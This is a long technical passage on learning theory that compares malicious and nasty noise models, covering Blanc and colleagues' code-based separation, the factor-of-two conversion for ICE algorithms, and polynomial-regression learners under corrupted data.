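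Always answering −1 would have zero error, but no concept in the class does this, and no mixture of them does either. Each concept answers +1 on exactly one input, so a mixture's probabilities of answering +1 on the 20 inputs add up to 1. In any mixture, at least one concept has a weight of 5% or less. If that concept is the target, the mixture has an error of at least 5%, nearly twice the optimal 2.6%. Majority votes remove most of these mistakes because, with equal weights, four of seven randomly drawn concepts almost never answer +1 on the same input. Blanc's hypothesis answers +1 on each input with a probability of only about 0.8%, nearly all of it from votes that use a single concept, and its error is also about 0.8%.

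This example depends on the learner not knowing the distribution. If the inputs are uniform, the noise is malicious and data are unlimited, a mixture of concepts is enough. A concept remains plausible only if every input appears with that concept's label at least as often as it would from the clean examples alone. Where two plausible concepts disagree on an input, both labels must appear that often, so the adversary must have added at least as many examples of that input as there are clean ones. It can do this on at most a fraction η/(1 − η) of inputs, and all plausible concepts agree everywhere else. Two concepts drawn independently from the same mixture disagree on any given input with probability at most ½. By the minimax theorem, some mixture therefore has an error of at most half of η/(1 − η) against every plausible concept.

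For the two keys, that mixture gives each key a weight of 50% and has an error of 1.75%. Blanc's algorithm has an error of 2.4% on the same data because it does not use the input distribution. But under label-only noise, mixtures do not reach the optimal error η even when the inputs are uniform, as with the 16 conjunctions that specify the first four bits. Blanc's general lower bound for mixtures is 2η(1 − η), almost twice the optimal error.

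## Can a noise rate be easy when corruption is random and intractable when it is chosen?

The class described so far separates malicious from nasty noise by less than a factor of two, because κ, the ratio of the two noise rates, has to be above ½. Blanc and colleagues make the gap arbitrarily large by putting a different code on the key side. If one-way functions exist, then for every ratio r there is a concept class with constant noise rates η_M and η_N, where η_M is at least r times η_N. A polynomial-time learner reaches error 4η_M + ε on uniform inputs under strong malicious noise at rate η_M, but no polynomial-time learner comes close to that error under nasty noise at rate η_N.

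The domain again has a key side and a value side. Each of the key side's w blocks stores one bit of a codeword, and a pseudorandom function labels the value side.

### Erasing a bit and flipping a bit

Suppose a block's true bit is −1 and the sample should contain 10,000 clean examples from that block. A malicious adversary can't remove these examples, but it can add 10,000 others from the same block with the label +1. The learner then receives equal numbers of both labels. It can't tell which is right, but it can detect the tampering, so it records the bit as "?", which coding theorists call an erasure. Adding another 20,000 false labels wouldn't help the adversary. The expected number of correct labels is known, so the learner can't rule out −1 as long as that label appears about 10,000 times.

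A nasty adversary can relabel the 10,000 clean examples so that the block looks exactly like an untouched block whose bit is +1. The learner then reads the wrong bit and cannot detect the error.

Both attacks use 10,000 corruptions. To separate the two noise models, Blanc and colleagues need a code that can be decoded after many erasures but not after a few well-chosen flips. They use codewords that consist almost entirely of +1s. A nasty adversary can flip the few −1s, which leaves a string of +1s whatever the codeword was. A malicious adversary can only replace the −1s with question marks, so the learner knows that every missing −1 is at one of those positions.

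### How many erasures a sparse codeword survives

For r = 2, Blanc and colleagues set η_N to 2^(−16), or 15 per million. Their formula gives η_M as 133 per million, so the actual ratio η_M/η_N is 8.7. The codewords have a −1 in at most 15 of every million blocks. The key side makes up about half of the domain, so the malicious adversary can erase up to 265 of every million blocks, enough to cover all the −1s and 250 of the +1s.

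If every string with so few −1s were a codeword, the learner would fail. There are about 10^24 ways to place 15 −1s among 265 question marks, and the codeword has to be much longer than a million bits. The code must therefore exclude most of these strings.

Blanc and colleagues use a linear code. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, a linear code is the set of strings that satisfy a fixed list of parity checks, each requiring the sum of certain bits to be even. The learner substitutes the bits it has read into the checks to get linear equations for the erased bits. It can solve these in polynomial time, as *Linear-time Erasure List-decoding of Expander Codes* notes for linear codes in general. If the checks are random, the equations usually have few solutions once there are more checks than erased bits.

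But each check also halves the number of sparse strings that qualify as codewords. About 2^(H(ω)w) strings of length w have at most a fraction ω of −1s, where

H(ω) = −ω log₂ ω − (1 − ω) log₂(1 − ω)

is the binary entropy function. With H(ω)w checks or more, hardly any sparse codeword would be left besides the string of all +1s, and there would be nothing to encode. The code therefore needs

fraction of blocks erased < checks per block < H(ω).

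For r = 2, these three numbers are 265.4, 266.0 and 266.2 per million, so the condition holds, though only just.

The unbounded ratio comes from the entropy function. For small ω, H(ω) is close to ω(log₂(1/ω) + 1.44). The nasty adversary has to flip a fraction ω of the blocks, while the malicious adversary can erase almost log₂(1/ω) + 1.44 times as many without defeating the code. At 15 per million this factor is 17.4, and it grows without limit as the −1s become rarer, because the position of a rare −1 carries more information. (The ratio of the noise rates is only half as large here because the key side is half of the domain and the printed attack spends only half of its budget.)

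The malicious adversary must be limited to erasing bits. The best codes that correct a fraction p of flipped bits need about H(p) checks per bit, compared with p for erasures. Correcting 265 flips per million bits would take about 3,500 checks per million, far more than the 266 per million that the sparse codewords can tolerate.

### Why the decoder must return a list

A code is (p, L)-erasure-list-decodable if, after an adversary erases any fraction p of the bits, at most L codewords match the rest. With unique decoding (L = 1), the noise rates could differ by at most a factor of about two. This is because two codewords with at most a fraction ω of −1s differ in at most a fraction 2ω of their positions, and an adversary that erases those positions leaves the learner unable to choose between them.

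List decoding allows many more erasures. Ding, Jin and Xing (2014) proved in *Erasure List-Decodable Codes from Random and Algebraic Geometry Codes* that a random linear code almost certainly tolerates any fraction of erasures that is below the number of checks per bit by a constant γ, with a list of at most 2^(O(1/γ)) codewords, however long the code is. Their proof puts the checks in a matrix with one column per codeword bit. If e bits are missing, there are 2^(e − r) solutions, where r is the rank of the e corresponding columns. In a random matrix, any given set of columns is so unlikely to have a much lower rank than expected that a union bound covers every set.

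Blanc and colleagues also count the sparse codewords. In a random linear code, any two different codewords other than the all-+1 string are independent, so they can calculate the variance of the number of sparse codewords and show that, with constant probability, the code contains at least half the expected number. Some code must therefore have both properties. They fix such a code as a public part of the class and discard its heavier codewords. The argument proves that the code exists without identifying it.

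The learner is efficient only in the sense that its running time grows polynomially with d. The list's length does not depend on d, but it can be enormous. For r = 2, the parameters give γ = 1.3 × 10^(−7), and the formula of Ding and colleagues allows a list of 2^(15,000,000) codewords. Generous estimates in the proof explain only part of this size. *Combinatorial limitations of average-radius list-decoding* (2012) proves that random linear codes almost always need lists exponential in 1/γ. At these parameters, its lower bound implies that some tolerated pattern of erasures leaves more than 10^37 candidates.

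### Turning a sparse codeword into a key

A pseudorandom function is guaranteed to look random only if its key is close to uniformly distributed. In the earlier class, the key was the message that the codeword encoded. That no longer works because only a tiny, irregular subset of messages have sparse codewords. The key could instead be a sparse codeword's index in a list of all sparse codewords, but the learner would then have to find a given codeword's index among exponentially many.

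Blanc and colleagues instead use a seeded extractor, an efficiently computable function Ext(W, q) that combines an unpredictable but non-uniform string W with a short, truly random seed q. If no value of W has a probability above 2^(−k), the extractor they use returns at least k/2 bits whose distribution is within a small total variation distance ν of uniform. Any test therefore accepts the extractor's output with a probability within ν of its probability of accepting uniform bits.

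Each concept corresponds to a sparse codeword W and a seed q. The key side stores W, and the value side stores the labels f_k(x), where k = Ext(W, q). Drawing W uniformly at random from 2^k sparse codewords gives each a probability of exactly 2^(−k), as the extractor requires.

The seed does not appear on the key side, so the learner has to guess it. This is feasible because the seed has only O(log(w/ν)) bits, so there are only polynomially many seeds even when ν shrinks polynomially with d. To guarantee a 128-bit key, the class needs 2^256 sparse codewords. With the parameters for r = 2, so few sparse strings pass the checks that the codewords must be almost four billion bits long.

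### Reading the codeword with a threshold

The learner knows that each block should contain

D = (1 − η_M)sn/w

clean examples on average, where n is the size of the sample and s is the key side's share of the domain. (The paper writes κ for this share.) It then takes three steps.

The learner first counts how often each label occurs in each block and treats a label as credible if it occurs at least D − n^0.51 times. The n^0.51 allowance covers random variation in the number of clean examples and becomes negligible compared with D as the sample grows. If only one label is credible, the learner records that label, and if both are, it records "?".

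Suppose D is 10,000 and the threshold is 9,400. If a block has 10,050 examples labelled +1 and 9,000 labelled −1, the learner reads +1. With another 1,000 false labels it writes "?", and it still does so with another 100,000. It never reads the wrong bit, because the coin tosses almost certainly leave enough clean examples in every block to keep the true label credible. Each question mark costs the adversary about D examples, so the fraction of blocks it can erase is at most about

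η_M/(s(1 − η_M)).

This rule needs no random rounding, because a strong attack and an overwhelming one produce the same question mark. But the learner must keep contradictory pairs. If the learner deleted them, a block with 10,000 correct labels and 20,000 false ones on the same inputs would be left with only 10,000 false labels. This is why no ICE algorithm can tolerate as much malicious noise on this class.

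Second, the learner solves the linear equations and lists every codeword that matches the bits it has read. The true codeword is almost certainly on the list.

Third, the learner combines each listed codeword with every possible seed, computes the labels that the resulting concept gives to the whole sample, and returns the concept with the fewest disagreements. The counting argument that gave a bound of 8η for the earlier learner gives 4η_M + ε here, with probability exponentially close to 1. The factor is 4 instead of 8 because this learner deletes nothing, so each corruption changes a concept's number of disagreements by at most two, not four.

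For r = 2, the bound is 0.053%. The agreement argument that improved the earlier learner's bound also applies here and lowers this bound to η_M/(1 − η_M), or 0.013%. Blanc's weighted majorities would halve that, since the list of candidates still has polynomial length.

### The attack that leaves only +1s

The nasty adversary relabels every example from a −1 block as +1. At most a fraction η_N of the blocks have the bit −1, and the key side receives only a fraction s of the examples, so the attack changes about sη_N of the sample, which is within the adversary's budget. Afterwards, every key-side example has the label +1 and the inputs are still uniformly distributed, so the key side would look the same for every other codeword in the class.

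No efficient learner can recover from this, because we could use such a learner to break the pseudorandom function. We have access to an unknown function g, which is either f_k for a random key k or a truly random function. We build a data set for the learner one example at a time. With probability s, we draw a random key-side input and label it +1. Otherwise we draw a random value-side input and label it with g.

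If g is f_k, this data set has almost exactly the distribution that the learner sees after the attack. The only difference is that k is uniform here but comes from the extractor in the class, which changes the learner's chance of success by at most ν. We can produce the data without knowing the key, the codeword or the seed, because the attack removes all information about them from the key side.

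We then run the learner and test its hypothesis on fresh value-side inputs. As with the earlier class, if the hypothesis were noticeably more than 50% accurate, we could tell that g is not truly random, so no efficient learner can achieve such accuracy on the value side.

### What gives the nasty adversary its advantage

The attack doesn't depend on the sample, so the adversary could commit to it before anyone draws an example. It also changes only labels. The class is therefore just as hard under label-only noise and agnostic noise at rate η_N, even though those adversaries, unlike the malicious one, can't write new inputs.

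Seeing the data first doesn't give adversaries a decisive advantage in general either. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that an algorithm that withstands an adversary who chooses corruptions before seeing the sample can be converted into one that withstands an adversary who chooses them afterward, as long as both can make the same kinds of corruption. The converted algorithm needs polynomially more examples, and for some problems, such as testing the mean of a Gaussian distribution, extra examples are unavoidable. The remaining explanation for the gap is that the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt.

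The separation also depends on the learner knowing the input distribution. If the learner had to succeed on every distribution, a malicious adversary could choose one that gives the −1 blocks no weight and plant inputs from those blocks with the label +1. If it planted the right number, the data would be identical to uniform data after the nasty attack, and the required malicious rate would be at most η_N. This is impossible on uniform inputs, because the −1 blocks always receive their share of clean examples. Blanc and colleagues use the same observation to prove that the two kinds of noise are equivalent for distribution-independent learners. Removing examples amounts to changing the distribution, and these learners must already handle any distribution.

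### A ceiling of 75%

The reduction limits accuracy only on the value side. A learner could still be right on the entire key side, so its overall accuracy can be as high as

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2,

apart from a vanishing term. Blanc and colleagues derive this formula and then state that it is below 51%, which would require s to be below 0.02. But their own parameters give an s of about 0.5015 for every r, so the ceiling is 75%. The current full version of the paper still has the 51% figure.

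A hypothesis that ignores the data reaches this ceiling. It answers +1 on the key side, where at most 15 blocks in a million have the bit −1, and guesses at random on the value side, for an error of about 25%. The formal theorem, which rules out an error of 49% for any efficient learner, is therefore false for the class as printed. The separation still holds, because an error of at least about 25% under nasty noise is far above the 0.053% guaranteed under malicious noise at a noise rate 8.7 times higher.

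Shrinking the key side alone would not fix the theorem. The paper chooses η_M so that η_M/(1 − η_M) equals H(η_N)/2. If the key side makes up a fraction s of the examples, the malicious adversary can then erase a fraction H(η_N)/(2s) of the blocks. The code works only if this fraction is below H(η_N), so s must be greater than ½.

A second change removes the problem. The printed attack uses only about half of the nasty adversary's budget, because half of the examples are on the value side. The fraction of −1s in the codewords can therefore rise from η_N to η_N/s. For r = 2 and s = 0.02, this allows a −1 in 763 of every million blocks. Relabelling them corrupts 2% of 763 per million examples, or 15 per million, which is exactly the budget. The malicious adversary can now erase 6,654 of every million blocks, since each block contains fewer clean examples, but the limit H(η_N/s) rises to 9,001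 per million. The same two noise rates then give a ceiling of 51%.

The repaired class also allows more freedom in choosing the number of checks. With 7,800 checks per million blocks, a 128-bit key needs a codeword of about 220,000 bits instead of four billion. Ding and colleagues' formula still allows a list of about 2^1,750 codewords.

### How the gap depends on the noise rate

With the codewords' share of −1s set to ω = η_N/s, the construction works whenever

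η_M/(1 − η_M) < s·H(ω).

The example for r = 2 uses tiny rates to simplify the proof. The table gives the rates that this condition allows for s = 0.02, where no efficient learner can exceed 51% accuracy under nasty noise.

| Largest share of −1 blocks (ω) | Nasty rate that makes the class hard | Malicious rates that remain easy | Ratio approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5% | below 1.6% | 3.2 |
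| 10% | 0.2% | below 0.93% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.02% | below 0.16% | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | below 0.023% | 11.4 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000002% | below 0.000043% | 21.4 |

A larger key side allows higher noise rates but also raises the upper bound on the malicious-noise learner's error. With s = 0.2 and ω = 10%, the class is hard to learn at a nasty noise rate of 2% but easy at malicious noise rates up to about 8.5%. Every efficient learner has an error of at least about 40% under that nasty noise, while the tighter analysis of the malicious-noise learner shows that its error is at most 9.3%.

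The ratio grows only with the logarithm of 1/ω, so very large gaps require extremely low noise rates. To reach a ratio of 100 with s = 0.02, the nasty rate has to fall to about 4 × 10^(−32), and the paper's formula sets it much lower, at 2^(−800). Even at 4 × 10^(−32), a sample would need more than 10^31 examples before the adversary could expect to corrupt one. The theorem still applies because it fixes the noise rate and lets d, and with it the sample size, grow without limit.

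## When does letting the adversary choose cost only a factor of two?

The unbounded gap between malicious and nasty noise depends on a learner that keeps contradictory pairs and uses them as evidence of tampering. For ICE algorithms, which delete such pairs, the gap is at most about a factor of two. Blanc and colleagues prove that, for any constant κ below ½, if an efficient ICE algorithm withstands malicious noise at rate η on some input distribution, then an efficient learner withstands nasty noise at rate κη on the same distribution.

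This covers many learners, including all correlational statistical query algorithms. If the learner knows the input distribution, it covers other statistical query algorithms too. These ask for the average of some function q(x, y) of an input and its label, which splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, +1) + q(x, −1)] + ½y[q(x, +1) − q(x, −1)].

The first part does not involve the label, so the learner can estimate its average by drawing its own inputs from the known distribution. Only the second part requires data, and it is a correlational query.

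### Two corruptions do the work of one

Suppose that the malicious noise rate is 0.1 and the sample has 1,000 examples. The coin tosses give the adversary about 100 of them and leave 900 clean. Now compare a nasty adversary that starts with 900 clean examples and replaces 45 of its choice, a rate of 5%. The malicious adversary can produce the same result in three steps:

1. It uses 45 of its examples to contradict the 45 clean ones that the nasty adversary would have replaced, repeating each input with the opposite label.
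2. It uses another 45 to insert the false examples that the nasty adversary would have inserted.
3. It turns its last ten into five contradictory pairs of its own.

An ICE algorithm deletes these 50 pairs, which include the 45 targeted clean examples. This leaves 855 clean examples and 45 false ones, exactly the nasty adversary's data set. (If some of the remaining false examples contradict clean ones, the algorithm deletes those pairs too, but it would do the same with the nasty data.) The algorithm therefore returns the same hypothesis in both cases, so its error guarantee for malicious noise also holds for nasty noise when it runs on a slightly smaller sample.

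In general, the malicious adversary gets a random number m of the n examples. The proof fixes one typical value of m and gives the new learner n − m examples, give or take one. The best value of m could depend on the unknown target, so the learner can instead choose m by tossing n coins. The number of nasty corruptions is also random, which is why κ has to be strictly below ½. If n is at least a constant times log(1/δ)/η, the nasty adversary almost never corrupts more than m/2 examples, and the conversion raises the failure probability from δ to at most 1.005δ.

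### The exact crossover

The proof's accounting supports a slightly higher nasty rate than η/2. The following calculation is not in the paper. A nasty adversary at rate ν corrupts ν(1−η)n of the (1−η)n clean examples. Imitating each corruption takes two of the malicious adversary's ηn examples, so the imitation works as long as 2ν(1−η) is at most η, or

ν ≤ η/(2(1−η)).

At η = 0.1 this is 5.6%, or 50 corruptions among 900 examples.

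For empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the conversion gives the best error guarantee possible for a deterministic hypothesis. ERM behaves like an ICE algorithm because a contradictory pair adds one disagreement to every concept's count. Its error under malicious noise at rate η is at most η/(1−η), which equals 2ν at the crossover. The conversion therefore guarantees an error of at most 2ν under nasty noise at rate ν.

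Blanc and colleagues use the hidden-key class to show that the nasty rate cannot be much higher in general. In this class, the key side stores an encoded key and a pseudorandom function labels the value side. In the earlier case, with η = 0.05, κ = 0.9 and a million examples, the key side receives 70,000 examples, in 1,000 blocks of about 70. The nasty adversary, at rate κη, or 4.5%, can corrupt about 45,000 of the million.

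In each block, the adversary replaces half of the examples with contradictions of the other half. If a block contains an odd number of examples, the adversary replaces the one left over with a correctly labelled example from the value side. This takes about 35,000 corruptions plus at most one per block, which is well within the budget. Every example on the key side now belongs to a contradictory pair, and the inputs of these pairs are uniformly distributed.

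Someone who doesn't know the key could produce the same kind of data by inventing the contradictory pairs. The argument used for the sparse codewords therefore applies again, and an efficient learner can do no better than guess on the value side. Even if the learner somehow got the whole key side right, its accuracy could not exceed

7% + ½ × 93% = 53.5%,

apart from a vanishing term. Under malicious noise at 5%, an ICE algorithm learns the same class with an error of at most 5.3%.

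The adversary could also do this without contradictory pairs, by flipping each key-side label with probability ½. This again corrupts about 35,000 examples and turns all the key-side labels into fair coin tosses. The flips change no inputs and don't depend on the sample, so the class is just as hard under label-only and agnostic noise.

When the key side makes up a fraction s of the domain, both attacks need a nasty rate just above s/2. An ICE algorithm can read the key under malicious noise at rate η if s is above η/(1−η). Choosing s just above this value gives a class that becomes intractable just above a nasty rate of η/(2(1−η)). The conversion stops working at the same rate, so the crossover is exact if one-way functions exist.

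The table shows what efficient learners can achieve on this class under nasty noise on either side of the crossover. It omits ε and vanishing terms.

| Malicious rate η | Nasty rate at the crossover | Error achievable just below it | Lowest possible error just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51% | 1.0% | at least 49.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | at least 47.4% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 11.1% | at least 44.4% |
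| 20% | 12.5% | 25% | at least 37.5% |

The crossover also confirms that the published tightness theorem needs the restriction that came from restoring its missing factor of 1 − η. In the earlier counterexample, κ = 0.52 and η = 0.05, so the nasty rate κη is 2.6%. This is just below the crossover of 2.63%, and at rates below the crossover the conversion rules out the gap that the theorem states.

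### How much foresight is worth

The argument above requires strong malicious noise, because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one only if it knows the whole data set before it writes anything. Under standard malicious noise, the adversary cannot contradict a clean example that has not arrived yet. Blanc and colleagues show that a learner can remove the advantage of knowing the data set in advance by collecting many more examples than it needs and running on a random subset of them.

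The proof replaces every example whose coin landed heads with a blank. A strong malicious adversary fills in the blanks after seeing everything else. A much weaker "committed" adversary chooses a distribution in advance and fills each blank with an independent draw from it. A standard malicious adversary can also do this, so any learner that withstands standard malicious noise withstands the committed adversary. It remains to show that a random subset of the strong adversary's data looks like data from a committed adversary.

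That step comes from *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, which illustrates the difficulty with coin tosses. Suppose the clean data are fair coin tosses and an adversary may change half of them. If it sees the tosses first, it can change whichever outcome is rarer, so that the data are all heads or all tails with equal probability. Neither independent draws from a single distribution nor a random subset of them can behave this way. But an adversary that must commit before seeing the data can produce the same result by tossing one coin to choose between all heads and all tails. A learner that succeeds against every committed adversary also succeeds against one that chooses its commitment at random.

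The general proof finds such a random commitment for any adversary. It conditions on the values of a small random part of the corrupted data. The pinning lemma then implies that a few examples chosen at random from the rest are almost independent of one another. Because the proof conditions on so little of the data, the distribution of these examples is usually still close to one that a committed adversary could have chosen.

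If the original learner uses n examples and may fail with an additional probability γ, the new one needs on the order of

n⁴(ln |X|)²/γ⁴

examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For n = 1,000, 40-bit inputs and γ = 0.01, this is about 10^23, even before the constant factor. The bound is polynomial but useless in practice. In the Gaussian testing problem, where extra examples are known to be unavoidable, the number needed rises from n to at least about n^(4/3).

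Blanc and colleagues use this equivalence to state their conversion for ICE algorithms that withstand only standard malicious noise. The error and the failure probability each rise by at most 2%. However, they apply the imitation argument to the learner that works on a random subset, without showing that this learner is still an ICE algorithm. The subset may include only one half of a contradictory pair, so adding a pair to the full data set could change the result. The missing step doesn't affect the conversion from strong malicious noise. It doesn't affect the crossover either, since the learner for the hidden-key class withstands strong malicious noise directly.

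### Why a test set is no longer enough

The factor 1/γ⁴ in the sample size means that very reliable learners need a huge number of examples. Reducing γ from 1% to one in a million multiplies the sample size by 10^16. Without noise, we can make a learner reliable with far fewer examples by running it on several independent samples, testing the resulting hypotheses on fresh examples and keeping the best. If each run fails with probability 10%, ten runs all fail with probability 10^(−10), so the test almost certainly finds a good hypothesis.

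Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the training and test examples together, so it can put information about the test set into the training data. Blanc and colleagues build an example in which this defeats the method completely. The class contains only two concepts, "always +1" and "always −1". With 1,000 training and test examples in total, there are 100,000 ordinary inputs, all equally likely. The domain also includes special inputs that never occur in clean data, each of which encodes a list of ordinary inputs.

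The learner first finds the more common label, which is almost certainly correct. With probability 90%, it returns the concept that always gives this label. Otherwise, it looks for a special input in its training data and returns a hypothesis that gives the correct label only on the special input and the inputs on that input's list. The learner's expected error is at most about 10%, whatever the adversary does.

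The adversary replaces its share of the examples with correctly labelled copies of one special input, which lists every ordinary input in the clean data set. If the training samples are reasonably large, almost all of them contain a copy. Each bad hypothesis is then right on the entire test set, although it is wrong on at least 99% of ordinary inputs. The good and bad hypotheses all have perfect scores, so choosing among them at random still gives a bad one about 10% of the time, however many hypotheses the learner trains. (A standard malicious adversary couldn't do this if the learner drew its test set after training.)

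Blanc and colleagues solve the problem by dropping the test. Their learner shuffles the data, splits them into k groups and trains one hypothesis on each. To label a new input, it picks one of the k hypotheses at random and uses its answer. The error of this randomised hypothesis is the average of the k errors. If the original learner has an expected error of at most ε under nasty noise, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average is at most

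ε + √(4.5 ln(2/δ)/k).

To keep the second term at 1% with δ = 0.001, the learner needs about 342,000 groups. Reducing δ to one in a million increases this only to about 653,000.

The usual proof that averages concentrate requires independent hypotheses, but here the adversary can coordinate its corruptions across groups. The groups' original clean examples are still independent, and the numbers of corruptions they receive are too, because of the shuffling. Suppose the adversary could push the average error well above ε with probability δ. Conditioning on its success changes the distribution of a randomly chosen group's clean data by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)) in total variation distance, where k is the number of groups. The same bound holds for the group's number of corruptions. For 342,000 groups and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 0.3%. An adversary attacking a single ordinary group could therefore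 imitate what happens in the chosen group almost perfectly. This would give the original learner an expected error above ε, which contradicts the assumption.

Averaging achieves less than selection does on clean data. In the example with the special inputs, it replaces a 10% chance of a 99% error with a near-certain error of about 10%. Averaging therefore helps most when the original learner's failure probability is already small compared with its error.

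### Learners that must work for every distribution

A learner that has to succeed on every input distribution can withstand nasty noise at the same rate as malicious noise, whether or not it is an ICE algorithm. Blanc and colleagues prove this by splitting each nasty corruption into a removal and an addition. They only need to consider an adversary that commits in advance, because the learner can run on a random subset of a larger sample.

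Such an adversary removes a fraction η of the clean distribution D and adds the same amount of false data. After the removal, the remaining examples are still correctly labelled, but their inputs follow a different distribution D′. The additions are then ordinary malicious noise on D′. A learner that reaches error ε under malicious noise on every distribution also reaches it on D′, which accounts for a fraction 1 − η of D. At worst, its hypothesis is wrong on everything that the adversary removed, so its error on D is at most

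ε(1 − η) + η.

In the earlier example of a conjunction that is positive on 1/32 of inputs, the adversary can remove all the positive examples. The distribution D′ then contains only negative inputs, so a hypothesis that always answers −1 has zero error on D′ and 3.1% error on D. This is within the 5% that the formula allows for η = 0.05 and ε = 0.

At the same noise rate, the formula converts ERM's error from 5.3% under malicious noise to 10% under nasty noise, and that of Blanc's randomised learner from 2.6% to 7.5%. Both nasty-noise errors are optimal when the distribution is unknown, so no general conversion can have a smaller overhead.

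The conversion extends two older methods from malicious to nasty noise. Kearns and Li's general method makes learners designed for noise-free data withstand a small amount of noise, and Servedio's 2003 smooth boosting algorithm combines many hypotheses that are only slightly better than guessing into an accurate one.

The argument fails for learners whose guarantees hold only for uniform inputs, because D′ is generally not uniform. The learner for the hidden-key class, for example, uses the number of clean examples each block should contain under the uniform distribution.

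### Does deleting contradictions ever hurt?

When inputs can repeat, deleting contradictory pairs makes the best achievable error worse. This follows from combining the ICE conversion with Blanc's lower bound, although neither paper states it. Suppose that an ICE algorithm has error e under strong malicious noise at rate η, whatever the distribution. It then has the same error under nasty noise at rates up to η/(2(1−η)). For classes with a large VC dimension, no learner can guarantee an error much below 3/2 of the nasty rate, so e must be at least about

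3η/(4(1−η)).

At η = 0.05 this is 3.9%, compared with 2.6% for Blanc's algorithm, which keeps the pairs. Some natural classes, such as linear threshold functions on many bits, have a large enough VC dimension.

The deletion loses information, as the earlier example with inputs A and B shows. Among 1,000 clean examples, A appears about 41 times, B about 50 times and each of 98 other inputs about nine times. A malicious adversary with 100 additional examples gives 41 false labels to A and 59 to B. After an ICE algorithm deletes the contradictory pairs, A is gone from the data and B appears about nine times with a false label, as often as each of the other 98 inputs appears with a true one. The algorithm can't tell which label is false, and its error is about 7%. A learner that keeps the pairs has many labels of each kind for both A and B, so it can toss a coin on both, for an error of about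 4.5%.

This example needs heavy points, so it doesn't apply to uniform inputs. There, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only η/(2(1−η)) for ICE algorithms, which already holds for all learners. Any disadvantage of ICE algorithms on uniform inputs would therefore have to come from the requirement of efficiency. They do have such a disadvantage on the sparse-codeword class used to prove the unbounded gap, but that class was designed for the purpose. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether ignoring contradictory examples is always the best strategy on natural classes. They also ask for a natural condition on the class, rather than on the algorithm, under which every efficient learner for malicious noise can be converted into one for nasty noise.

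## Which natural function classes can be learned efficiently at constant noise rates?

Besides the artificial hidden-key and sparse-codeword classes, researchers have found learners that tolerate constant noise rates for classes long studied without noise, such as constant-depth circuits and linear threshold functions. Most of these learners rely on low-degree polynomials being close to the functions in these classes on uniform inputs. Fitting a polynomial to data is a convex problem solvable in time polynomial in the number of coefficients, whereas ERM may require searching the whole class.

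### Learning by fitting a polynomial

Every function on strings of d bits is a weighted sum of parity functions, so it is also a polynomial in the bits. The majority of three bits, for example, equals

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The weight of a parity is the average, over all inputs, of its product with the function, so a learner can estimate the weight from random examples. By Parseval's identity, the squares of the weights add up to 1. Estimating all 2^d weights of a function on d bits would take too long, but only about d^k parities involve at most k bits. When d is 40, for example, 10,701 parities involve at most three bits.

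The low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) estimates only these weights, adds up the corresponding terms and predicts the sign of the sum. Suppose that the squared weights of the omitted parities add up to ε. This total equals the average squared difference between the target and the shortened polynomial. Wherever the polynomial has the wrong sign, the difference is at least 1, so the error is at most ε, apart from estimation error. (The bound can be pessimistic. Omitting x₁x₂x₃ from the majority of three bits leaves out a quarter of the total, but the sign is still right on every input.)

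Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size have almost all their Fourier weight on parities whose number of bits is at most a power of log d. Their algorithm therefore learns these circuits in quasipolynomial time. It fails on a parity of many bits because all of that function's weight is on one high-degree term.

The low-degree algorithm also tolerates flipped labels. Each flip changes a label by 2, so if an agnostic adversary flips the labels on a fraction η of inputs, the average squared difference between the noisy and true labels is 4η. Dropping the high-degree terms cannot increase this difference, and the algorithm's error is at most 4η + ε.

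Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio improved on this with L1 polynomial regression. Their learner finds the polynomial p of degree at most k that minimises the average of |y − p(x)|, then predicts +1 wherever p(x) exceeds the threshold that best fits the labels. Suppose some such polynomial p* differs from the target by at most ε on average. A flipped label adds at most 2 to the absolute difference, so the average for p* on the noisy data is at most 2η + ε, and the average for the fitted polynomial is no larger. By the random-threshold argument described earlier, the predictor with the best threshold disagrees with at most half that fraction of the labels, or η + ε/2. Up to a fraction η of the labels are false, so the predictor's error against the target is at most 2η + ε/2.

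### A few planted inputs can break the regression

This argument works only if the inputs are clean. Suppose the target is the majority of 1,001 bits and the learner fits a polynomial of degree 1. Let S be the sum of the bits, which has an average absolute value of about 25 on uniform inputs. On clean data, the best fit is about 0.027·S, and its sign is exactly the majority. An adversary that can only flip labels has little effect. Even if it flips the labels of the 5% of examples with the largest sums, the fitted slope stays positive, and the best threshold still recovers the majority function.

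Suppose the adversary now replaces 5% of the examples with copies of the input whose bits are all +1, labelled −1. On that input S equals 1,001, so the previous fit would predict about 27 where the label is −1. Adding a small slope t to a constant polynomial moves the prediction about 25t closer to the label on an average clean example, but 1,001t further away on each planted one. Averaged over the whole data set, this reduces the error by about 24t on the clean examples and increases it by about 50t on the planted ones. The best polynomial of degree 1 is then the constant −1, and the resulting hypothesis is wrong on half of all inputs. The adversary doesn't need to repeat an input, because random strings in which about 90% of the bits are +1 have the same effect.

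The learner can detect this attack by computing the average of the polynomial S²/1,001, which is 1 on clean inputs but about 51 on the corrupted data. Deleting every input on which |S| exceeds 190 would remove all the planted examples and only about two clean ones in a billion. The adversary could instead plant inputs with S around 63, which are fairly ordinary and would survive the deletion. But these would reduce the benefit of a slope t by only about 3t, compared with a gain of 24t from the clean examples.

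In general, the learner doesn't know which polynomial the adversary will exploit, so it has to check all polynomials of low degree at once.

### Constant-depth circuits under nasty noise

The circuit learner of Klivans and colleagues performs this check by linear programming. It first generates its own reference sample of uniform inputs, which need no labels. It then repeats the following steps:

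1. It considers polynomials of degree at most k that are non-negative on all the inputs at hand and average at most ε/4 on the reference sample. Among these, it finds the one with the largest total over the remaining data.
2. If this total is at most ε times the original number of examples, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a threshold that the polynomial exceeds at least twice as often on the data as on the reference sample, plus a small margin. It deletes every example above this threshold.

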